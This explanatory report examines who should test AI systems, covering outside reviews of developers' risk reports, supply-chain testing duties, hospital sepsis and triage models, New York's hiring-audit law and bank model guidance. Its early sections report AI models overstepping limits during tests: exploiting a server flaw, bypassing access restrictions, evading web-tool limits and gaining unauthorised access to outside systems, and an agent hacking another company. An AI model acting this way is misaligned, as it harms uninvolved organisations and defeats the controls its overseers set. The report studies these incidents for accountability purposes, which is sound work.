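Anthropic's report of February 2026 concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on an internal survey about use of the model. That spring, METR (2026) objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that arrived later, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed on the earlier evidence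 alone.

In November METR published a third review, this time with extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. METR and Anthropic thus judged the same models differently against Anthropic's own threshold. Readers can check little of METR's judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

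These reviews are evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic was hiding a known danger, since outsiders who saw unpublished material kept reaching the same overall conclusion. They are weaker evidence that a company's written case is enough, and they cover only one company, which chose to invite the review.

The evidence may be weak for reasons other than bias. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls companies' claims on the subject too imprecise to verify or disprove. An independent tester would also lack a settled method, but would have less reason to call the result reassuring.

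### When a test affects outsiders

Tests can also harm people who have no connection with the company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It called the real-world impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

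Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the test environments. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic considers these incidents much less severe than some earlier ones. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth, from January 2026, after staff gathering material for METR in August noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. The company then scanned a broader set of 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

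Having someone other than the developer run the tests would not remove the danger. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations.

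Responsibility for such harm could fall on the developer that supplied a model without its usual safeguards, the contractor that built the test, or whoever ran it. The party that decides to run a test is the natural first choice, because it can insist on checking the connections or call the test off. It could then recover costs from a contractor whose mistake caused the harm. On this view, Anthropic would be the first to answer for its own tests, and the British institute for the test it ran. A developer that hands over a model with safeguards removed would still have to warn the tester about anything it knew the model might do.

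When a test reaches someone else's systems, the owners need to know quickly so that they can look for damage and fix the security weakness. Legal deadlines for disclosure usually run from when a company discovers an incident. European data-protection law, for example, allows 72 hours to tell the authorities about a breach of personal data. Such a deadline would have done little for the organisation affected in January, because Anthropic did not discover the incident until August. The tester would also need a duty to check its logs promptly after each test.

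The company's interest can also affect how it explains an incident. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the model: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The letter's explanation implies that Anthropic needs a better test environment, while the paper's implies that it also needs to change how it trains its models.

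### The case for testing in-house

No outside evaluator has routine access to records on the scale of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, which included training environments as well as tests. A developer can also examine a model during training, and the staff who find a fault can work with those able to fix it. Outside scrutiny still helped, since Anthropic found the missing transcripts only because it was preparing to share them.

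Companies also publish results that count against them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses some of the disclosures in the August document, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and failing to monitor agents that had access to sensitive resources. An outsider would have had little chance of discovering either.

Some self-evaluations have changed how a model was released. In May 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. It could not determine whether the model had crossed its danger threshold, so it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Amodei has since cited worrying results from such trials as a reason for the company's strong biological safeguards, which he counts among the measures that have cost it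 business.

More recently, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's newsletter *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The model had crossed the threshold that OpenAI calls "critical", at which its policy requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that Astra was still on track for wide release, and OpenAI later released it.

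A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent under test had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, which surprised OpenAI's officials. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. That decision followed an accident that outsiders could see, so it is weaker evidence for self-evaluation than the pause eleven days before.

These cases show that commercial pressure does not always stop developers from disclosing bad results. They can't show how often it does, because outsiders can't count the results that companies hide.

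### Who decides which risks are tolerable

Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that a problem would remain even if a developer tested thoroughly, published everything and followed its own rules. The developer would still have chosen the risk categories, set the thresholds and judged its own safeguards sufficient, so the party whose conduct is in question would have decided which risks are tolerable.

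The argument depends on a distinction between safety and security. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where current social values determine what is tolerable. A security policy, by contrast, sets out what a system may and may not do, and its owner decides what to allow. Singhal examined the safety frameworks in which leading developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and concluded that these frameworks fit the definition of security better. Meta's framework, for instance, commits the company to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but lets Meta decide which levels are acceptable. Singhal argues that laws requiring companies to publish and follow such frameworks reinforce this arrangement, because the companies still write the rules.

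The "conscience" of the title is the judgment that developers train into a model so that it refuses harmful requests. It comes from the people who produced the training data, ranked the model's answers and wrote its guiding principles. When a company reports that a model "went rogue", Singhal wants to know who connected it to which tools, and who decided this was safe. Anthropic's accounts of its hacking incidents partly meet this demand because they mention the configuration error and the missing safeguards, but they focus on the model's behaviour.

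Developers can reply that their frameworks already consider how people will use a model, and that the model's abilities are a reasonable starting point. Singhal grants the second point and accepts that safeguards on models are necessary. Singhal also leaves open how well the frameworks work, so the paper does not show that companies have set their thresholds too low. A cautious company might choose a stricter limit than the public would.

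The objection to the company's role still holds in that case, because it concerns who has the authority to accept a risk on other people's behalf. Internal testers can supply much of the evidence for deciding whether to accept the risk, but their expertise does not entitle their employer to make that decision. Singhal adds that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who deploy and use the model, so a company that tests only the model has examined only part of the system.

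## Dividing the duty by what is being tested

No single party can easily collect all the evidence about an AI system and the people who use it. Weidinger and colleagues assign the lead on each kind of evaluation to whoever is best placed to carry it out.

Under this rule, developers lead on capability evaluations because they know and control what they build. Application developers lead on human-interaction evaluations, which include checking whether a product works for different groups of people and has side effects on them. Governments, civic groups and other third parties are often best placed to lead on systemic-impact evaluations because they may have access to public data and specialist knowledge of fields such as public health. Governments are also responsible for public safety over the long periods that such studies can take.

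Weidinger and colleagues give every party some responsibility for all three kinds of evaluation, including those that another party leads. For example, an application developer that trains a model further should test what it changed, and its records of how customers use the product can help people who study wider effects. Deployers lead none of the three, even though the paper calls for testing human interaction in real settings such as hospitals.

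### A triage assistant in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant for its emergency department. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms, and the assistant suggests how urgently a doctor should see that patient. The vendor is an application developer. It took a general-purpose model from a large AI company and trained it further on old triage notes. The parties might divide the testing like this:

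| Kind of evaluation | Tests | Who runs them | A fault that the other tests would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Medical questions in several languages; thousands of written cases, including rare diseases; attempts to get around the safeguards | The developer for the original model, the vendor for its own version | The assistant rates a rare heart condition as minor |
| Human interaction | Nurses assess practice cases with and without the assistant, then use it under observation in the department | The vendor, with the hospital's staff | After weeks of good advice, tired nurses stop questioning low ratings |
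| Systemic impact | A comparison of waiting times, admissions and deaths across many hospitals, before and after they adopt the assistant | A health authority or university researchers | Every hospital in the region sends more borderline patients to the same specialist unit, which can't cope |

A trial in one emergency department would probably miss the heart condition because too few patients have it. Tests on written cases would not reveal that the nurses had stopped questioning the ratings, since the assistant's answers are the same whether or not anyone checks them. Each hospital's figures could look normal while the specialist unit filled up, because each hospital would be sending it only a few extra patients.

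### What has to pass between the parties

The vendor needs the developer's test results, and the hospital needs the vendor's. If the developer found that its model makes more mistakes in Portuguese but didn't tell the vendor, the vendor might sell the assistant to a hospital with many Portuguese-speaking patients. The vendor could repeat the developer's tests, but it would have less access to the model, and it might assume that someone had already checked.

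Test results are of little use without a statement of the system's known limits and intended uses. If the vendor tested the assistant only on adults and did not say so, the hospital might use it for children. The reported accuracy would be correct for adults, but the hospital could not use it to judge how well the assistant works for children.

The hospital also needs notice of updates. Suppose it finishes a careful three-month trial in May, and in June the developer replaces the model with one that is better on average. The hospital's results now describe a system it no longer uses, and its staff don't know they need to retest.

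*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case. A company updates the software that transcribes doctors' speech into patient records. The new version is better overall but worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. A second company's model uses those records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it begins to underestimate the risk for some patients. The second company has changed nothing and may not know the first one exists. A hospital that switches to a rival sepsis model may see no improvement if that model uses the same faulty records.

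Hospitals also have to send incident reports back to the vendor. If a nurse notices that the assistant rated a stroke as minor and the report stays inside the hospital, other hospitals will keep using an assistant with the same fault. A vendor that receives similar reports from ten hospitals can also see a pattern where a single case may look like bad luck.

The vendor and the developer need usage data too, because people find uses that nobody planned. Nurses might start asking the triage assistant about drug doses. If the vendor never learns of this, it will keep testing urgency ratings and not the riskier use. Patient privacy limits what a hospital can share, but counts of each kind of question nurses ask would often be enough.

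### Why the information does not arrive

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, a conceptual and legal analysis without interviews or measurements, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) attribute some of these failures to the structure of the industry. They call the point beyond which a company cannot see who else is in its supply chain the "accountability horizon". A company generally knows its own suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little beyond that. The hospital knows its vendor and may know whose model the vendor uses, but it probably doesn't know who labelled the training data.

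This is a problem for any rule based on who is best placed to evaluate. To assess the risks of the triage assistant, someone would have to know both how the developer made the model and how nurses use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often nobody knows enough about both, or controls enough of both. They also point out that testing the parts separately may not adequately test the whole system, because each supplier may have tested its part against different threats.

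Unequal bargaining power makes the problem worse. A small vendor may depend completely on a large AI company, which has many customers and depends little on any one of them. According to Cobbe and colleagues, large providers use this position to offer standard contracts in which they disclaim liability and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service. The vendor can ask for notice of updates but may be unable to insist on it.

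Companies can also change a system without changing the model, by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's request. Each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions, and deployers and users will often be unaware of what others have added, as *Position is Power* (2025) points out. The vendor might tell the assistant not to alarm patients, and the hospital might tell it to use the most urgent category sparingly. Either instruction could be harmless alone, but together they might push urgency ratings too low.

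People also fail to pass on information because they don't think it's their job to do so. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, drawn from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that someone else in the supply chain should deal with it.

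People who made general-purpose tools said they could not know how others would use them. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and whose customer's pipe ends up as a gun barrel. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing parts did not think it was his job to address bias in them, and said that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead who worked closer to the users, at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients, was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers.

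Widder and Nafus recruited some of their participants through existing contacts and interviewees' referrals, and all but one were men. They also interviewed them before ChatGPT appeared, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are today. It does suggest that assigning responsibility by position in the chain may fail even when everyone means well. If the model's developer and the vendor both think like the people in this study, each will expect the other, or the hospital, to test for bias.

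The participants did sometimes look beyond their own part. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. Another participant's company cancelled a customer's contract after press reports of unethical use. Widder and Nafus suggest building on such links between suppliers and the people who use their products. Customers could routinely question their suppliers, backed by contracts, and each company could add what it learns to a model card, a short document on a model's uses and limits. The triage vendor could then record on the developer's card that the model confuses two drug names, and the next vendor would see it.

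### Agents assembled from several suppliers' parts

AI agents, which take actions through software tools, add more systems to the chain. If the triage assistant could also order blood tests and reserve beds, its behaviour would depend on the laboratory's software and the hospital's booking system as well as on the model.

Recent work on agents supports dividing the testing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's developer can't fully foresee risks that arise only with particular tools in a particular setting, so managing those risks has to continue after deployment. But some protections work better in the model. For example, preventing an agent from repeating sensitive training data is more reliable if the model's developer does it once than if every application developer builds a separate safeguard.

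Few companies that build agents have published their share of the tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Across all 30, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries they tried to fill in. Some of these companies may have run tests without publishing the results, but a customer choosing an agent cannot tell.

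Even finding out who supplies whom is difficult. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model providers and used automated searches to collect more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. They identified relationships among about 9,700 organisations, but their map is still incomplete, partly because public documents leave out private deals. A hospital has far less time for such research.

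According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers might keep quiet about a risk to protect commercial secrets, they might not know they created it, or it might arise only when several suppliers' parts work together. A duty to share information would help with secrecy, but suppliers can't disclose risks they don't know about, so somebody has to test the assembled system for those.

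Hiring software shows why testing each part of a system separately may not be enough. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, reviewed research on AI hiring tools and analysed three laws that govern them. They argue that a program that reads CVs may show no bias by itself but contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking program and cut-off score. Every supplier could believe it had complied with the law while the whole system treated applicants unfairly. An annual audit may miss this because suppliers update their parts between audits.

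Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperated. Their literature review can't establish that, and the claim fits poorly with their proposal to audit complete systems. Still, such an audit would require access that no party has by default, so someone would have to arrange that access.

### What companies and campaigners told the US government

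In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, invited comments on how to make AI companies accountable. It concluded in its report the next year that both developers and deployers should be accountable. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) also calls for developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and for deployers to tell developers about changes they make and the effects they see.

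Some commenters wanted more emphasis on either development or deployment. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on the organisations that deploy algorithms, because they make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, thought it was not enough to test a model only under the conditions its developer intends. ARC wanted testers to be able to train the model further, as a customer or an attacker might. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that tests before release may not show how a system behaves in a particular setting afterwards.

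They disagreed more sharply about what should be compulsory. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) reports that BSA, a software trade group, supported compulsory impact assessments for both developers and deployers, but thought these should be internal assessments rather than independent audits. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wanted developers of the most general models to undergo outside audits before and after release. The technology trade group TechNet called compulsory outside audits premature, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, preferred that companies assess themselves.

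Leading AI companies also disagreed. Anthropic recommended compulsory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments to it, according to NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024). The labour federation AFL-CIO wanted compulsory audits. But the campaign groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC argued in a joint paper, quoted by NTIA, that systems built mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the largest companies, burden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law.

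These positions date from 2023, and some may have changed. Federal practice on pre-release testing has so far stayed closer to what OpenAI asked for, since developers still participate voluntarily.

### Able, willing and trustworthy

The phrase "best placed" can mean that a party is able to run a test, willing to run it, or likely to report the result honestly. Weidinger and colleagues mainly mean ability. The triage vendor can study how nurses use its product because it holds the usage records. But it may not be willing to, since finding that nurses rely on the assistant too much could reduce its sales. If the vendor does run the study, the hospital has reason to wonder whether the vendor would publish a bad result.

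The rule is still useful because the vendor can collect the evidence while the hospital or a regulator judges it. A law or contract can also require a study that the vendor would rather avoid.

Further training makes it harder to separate the developer's tests from the application developer's. Suppose the original model refuses to discuss lethal doses of medicines. A triage assistant has to discuss them because some patients arrive after an overdose, so the application developer trains the model to stop refusing. The new version might also answer people who want to harm themselves or someone else. The original developer's safety results no longer apply, and only the application developer knows what changed to make them invalid.

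*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that companies that modify someone else's model can weaken its safety features or add capabilities, sometimes without intending to. A small vendor may not know how to test for dangerous abilities, and the original developer, which does, may never see the modified model. The vendor could ask the developer to rerun its safety tests on the new version, or pay an outside evaluator to do so.

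### One answerable party for each test

A duty that every party shares may go undone, and the interviews by Widder and Nafus suggest that this is a realistic worry. The best response is to make one named party accountable for each test, even if several help carry it out. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes a way of modelling who is responsible for what in safety-critical AI systems, so that organisations can settle this during development rather than after an accident.

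For the triage assistant, the developer could be responsible for testing the original model and for warning customers before it changes. The vendor could be responsible for the assembled product because it chose the parts, and this would include faults that arise only when the parts work together. It would also be responsible for the study with nurses and for retesting after an update. The hospital could be responsible for giving the vendor access to the department and for reporting what goes wrong. The parties would also need to settle questions that *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises about agents, such as who may suspend approval and what happens when someone connects the system to a new tool.

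Assigning a duty to a party helps only if that party can get what it needs to carry it out. Cobbe and colleagues objected to a draft of the European Union's AI Act for this reason. Under the draft, a customer that used a general AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended could have become responsible for the service's training and testing, which the customer could neither see nor change. The triage vendor would be in a similar position if it had to answer for updates that the developer never announced. The vendor could refuse to build on a model unless the developer promised notice, but there are so few model families that this threat may not persuade the developer. A duty on the vendor to retest therefore requires a duty on the developer to tell it about changes.

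Systemic-impact evaluations are the hardest to assign in this way, because "governments and other third parties" does not identify anyone specific. A university or civic group may do excellent research on how the assistant affects a region's hospitals, but nobody can hold it to account if it chooses to study something else. Someone would have to give a specific public body, such as the regional health authority, the job and the money to do it.

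## What deployers can test and how well they do it

Weidinger and colleagues propose dividing evaluation into three kinds, none of them led by deployers, but deployers have information that nobody else has. A hospital knows which patients it treats, how its nurses respond to a warning, how fast its laboratory works and what happens to each patient afterwards. The developer usually sees little of this, so it can't tell whether a system that passed its tests will work in a particular hospital.

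### Why a system that passed can fail locally

Suppose an AI system warns doctors about a dangerous infection. At every hospital it catches 60 per cent of the patients who have the infection and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who don't. At a specialist hospital, 100 of every 1,000 patients have the infection. The system flags 60 of them and wrongly flags 90 others, so 40 per cent of its warnings are right. At a small general hospital, 20 of every 1,000 patients have it. The system flags 12 of them and wrongly flags 98 others, so 11 per cent of its warnings are right. Doctors there may start to ignore its warnings, although the software is the same at both hospitals and the developer reported its error rates correctly.

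Error rates also vary from place to place. A model that relies on a blood test will do worse where the laboratory is slow, and a correct warning achieves nothing if the nurse who receives it has learned to dismiss warnings.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the software in which many American hospitals keep their patient records. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays.

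Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients.

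*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests two reasons why Epic's tests of this first version disagreed with outsiders' tests. The model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could look accurate without giving them new information. Comparing its scores with nonclinical records of who had sepsis may also have distorted the results.

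Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies, from slightly worse than guessing to about as good as Epic had reported. Differences in method may explain some of that spread, but a hospital could not have predicted its own result from any one study.

The 2021 figures predate the current version, which Epic released in November 2022 and which hospitals can train on data from their own past patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic also built this version around a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It performed better than the first version at all four, and its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 was in line with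 the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found. But the four sites still differed in ways that matter to any hospital planning to use it.

| Health system | AUC | Score cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
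| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, and no test at Emory could have revealed this. The last column shows patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of evaluation, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in that situation, so the accuracy figures exclude these patients. Their number depends partly on how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood.

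False alarms remain a problem, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins in the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. All four health systems had trained the model on their own patients, so the study can't show how it performs at a hospital that skips this step. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

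### How many hospitals test

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), by Paige Nong and colleagues, used 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey to measure how common local testing is. About 65 per cent of the hospitals used predictive models, and most of those models came from the company that supplied the hospital's record software, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61 per cent had checked accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to test them than hospitals that used them for outpatient follow-up.

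Hospitals tested more often if they had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger system, according to Healthcare Dive. Nong told the University of Minnesota that better-funded hospitals can often design models around their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while others buy products "off the shelf". The hospitals that test least therefore often have the most reason to test, because the models they buy were built on data from patients elsewhere.

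Figures for 2024 look much better. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 82 per cent evaluated it for accuracy, 74 per cent for bias, and 79 per cent monitored it after introducing it, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025). Practice may have improved, but probably not by enough to explain a rise of 30 percentage points in bias testing within a year. Nong's team counted only tests on a hospital's own data, and the later figures may include looser checks.

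The federal office for health information technology, ASTP (2025), also reports that fewer hospitals tested all or most of their models. A hospital that tested only one model out of ten would still count as testing. Three-quarters of hospitals also reported that several entities were accountable for evaluation, which creates a risk that none of them does it. These surveys cover predictive models such as Epic's, so they don't show how often hospitals test chatbots or other generative AI.

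### New York City's hiring law

Hospitals in these surveys mostly decided for themselves whether to test, but New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, made testing compulsory for employers. Mayuga (2025), who then led the city agency that enforces the law, told a council committee that employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must hire an independent auditor, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

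Most employers lease these tools from software vendors, but the law puts the duty on employers alone. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. This is a problem because typically neither the employer nor its auditor can examine the vendor's training data or how its software works.

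The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

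In late 2023 Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time. The sample leaned towards employers that recruit Cornell University students, and the searchers could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

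Nobody can tell whether these numbers reflect the mass disobedience they suggest. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two companies use the same program to score CVs. The law applies to the one that interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores, but not to the one that tells its recruiters to give the score no more weight than work experience. Applicants can't see how recruiters weigh the score, so they can't tell whether the law applies.

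Each employer decides for itself which description fits. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when a missing audit might mean that an employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or has decided its tool falls outside the rules.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit. The city could fine an employer at most about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but the published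 audits probably show better results than the unpublished ones.

Enforcement did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The agency found one problem in the 32 published bias audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency had not consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

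Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more staff and money, and a division for research and data analysis, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities.

Employers' failure to produce more audits is weak evidence that they couldn't test their tools, because so few had to show that they had tried. It is more useful for deciding how to write such a duty. If a rule covered every employer that used a scoring tool, however much weight its recruiters gave the score, an inspector could at least tell whether an employer without an audit had broken the rule or didn't need one.

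### Banks and the models they buy

Bank supervisors have long been able to ask about a missing test, because they examine banks regularly and can request their records. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in guidance known as SR 11-7 that they expected banks to validate the models they bought as well as those they built. If a vendor kept its code secret, the bank was to rely more on other evidence, including comparisons between the model's predictions and the bank's own results.

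The agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, but the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the principle. It describes validating vendor products as an important part of managing risk, whether the bank's staff or outsiders do the work, even when the vendor withholds code and data. Under the guidance, a bank should understand how the vendor designed the model and what data went into it, and keep checking the predictions against actual outcomes. The bank should also ensure "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed.

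The new guidance is less demanding in other respects. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026), though they can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists "streamlined" expectations for validating vendors' models among the main changes.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as new and rapidly changing. A large bank that buys a conventional model to predict loan defaults has detailed advice on how to check it, but if it buys a chatbot to answer mortgage questions, the guidance says only that the bank's general risk management should determine the controls. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including these systems.

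Bank examiners have begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). A group of attorneys general wants Congress to go further. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

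Guidance shows what supervisors want from banks, not how well banks do it. Banks also have advantages that other deployers lack. They lose money when a credit model is wrong, and they eventually learn which borrowers repaid. An employer that rejects a good applicant because of a faulty score may never find out. (A bank doesn't find out about good borrowers it turned away either, so even its records are incomplete.)

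### Testing an application from the outside

An organisation that can't see inside a model can still test the finished product. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe a method they tried at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, on two chatbots it was preparing for public release.

The team first chose the harms that mattered for a government chatbot: offensive or otherwise undesirable content, unqualified professional advice, and political statements. The list depends on the product. A chatbot that teaches biology has to discuss medical subjects, for example, so the team would not test whether it refuses to. They then wrote 1,600 prompts meant to provoke these harms, and made 33,600 harder ones by putting the originals into known templates for getting around safeguards.

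The testers sent prompts to the whole application, including its instructions and filters, and looked only at the replies. They used refusal as a cautious stand-in for safety, and a second language model judged whether the chatbot had refused. Goh and colleagues advise checking such a judge against human ratings, because its mistakes carry over into the result. The safety score is the share of prompts that got a safe reply, so a chatbot that replied safely to 1,520 of the 1,600 basic prompts would score 95 per cent.

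Goh and colleagues leave each organisation to decide whether 95 per cent is enough, and suggest reading through the failures. They warn that a perfect score doesn't mean zero risk, and that a poor one doesn't always rule out release, since measures such as requiring users to log in can make attacks less likely. A chatbot that refused every question would score well, so deployers need to test usefulness separately.

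Deployers can use the method without help from the model's developer, and it catches faults that their own instructions or documents introduced. But it is still a capability evaluation, so it doesn't show whether citizens believe a wrong answer about their benefits.

Goh and colleagues intend testing at this level to complement developers' tests, but they also warn that it "may inadvertently shift the burden of evaluation away from frontier model developers". A developer could cite its customers' testing as a reason to do less, and few customers could run the tests it dropped. A government department can find out whether its chatbot gives legal advice, but it lacks the specialists and access to find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

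### Help for deployers that cannot test alone

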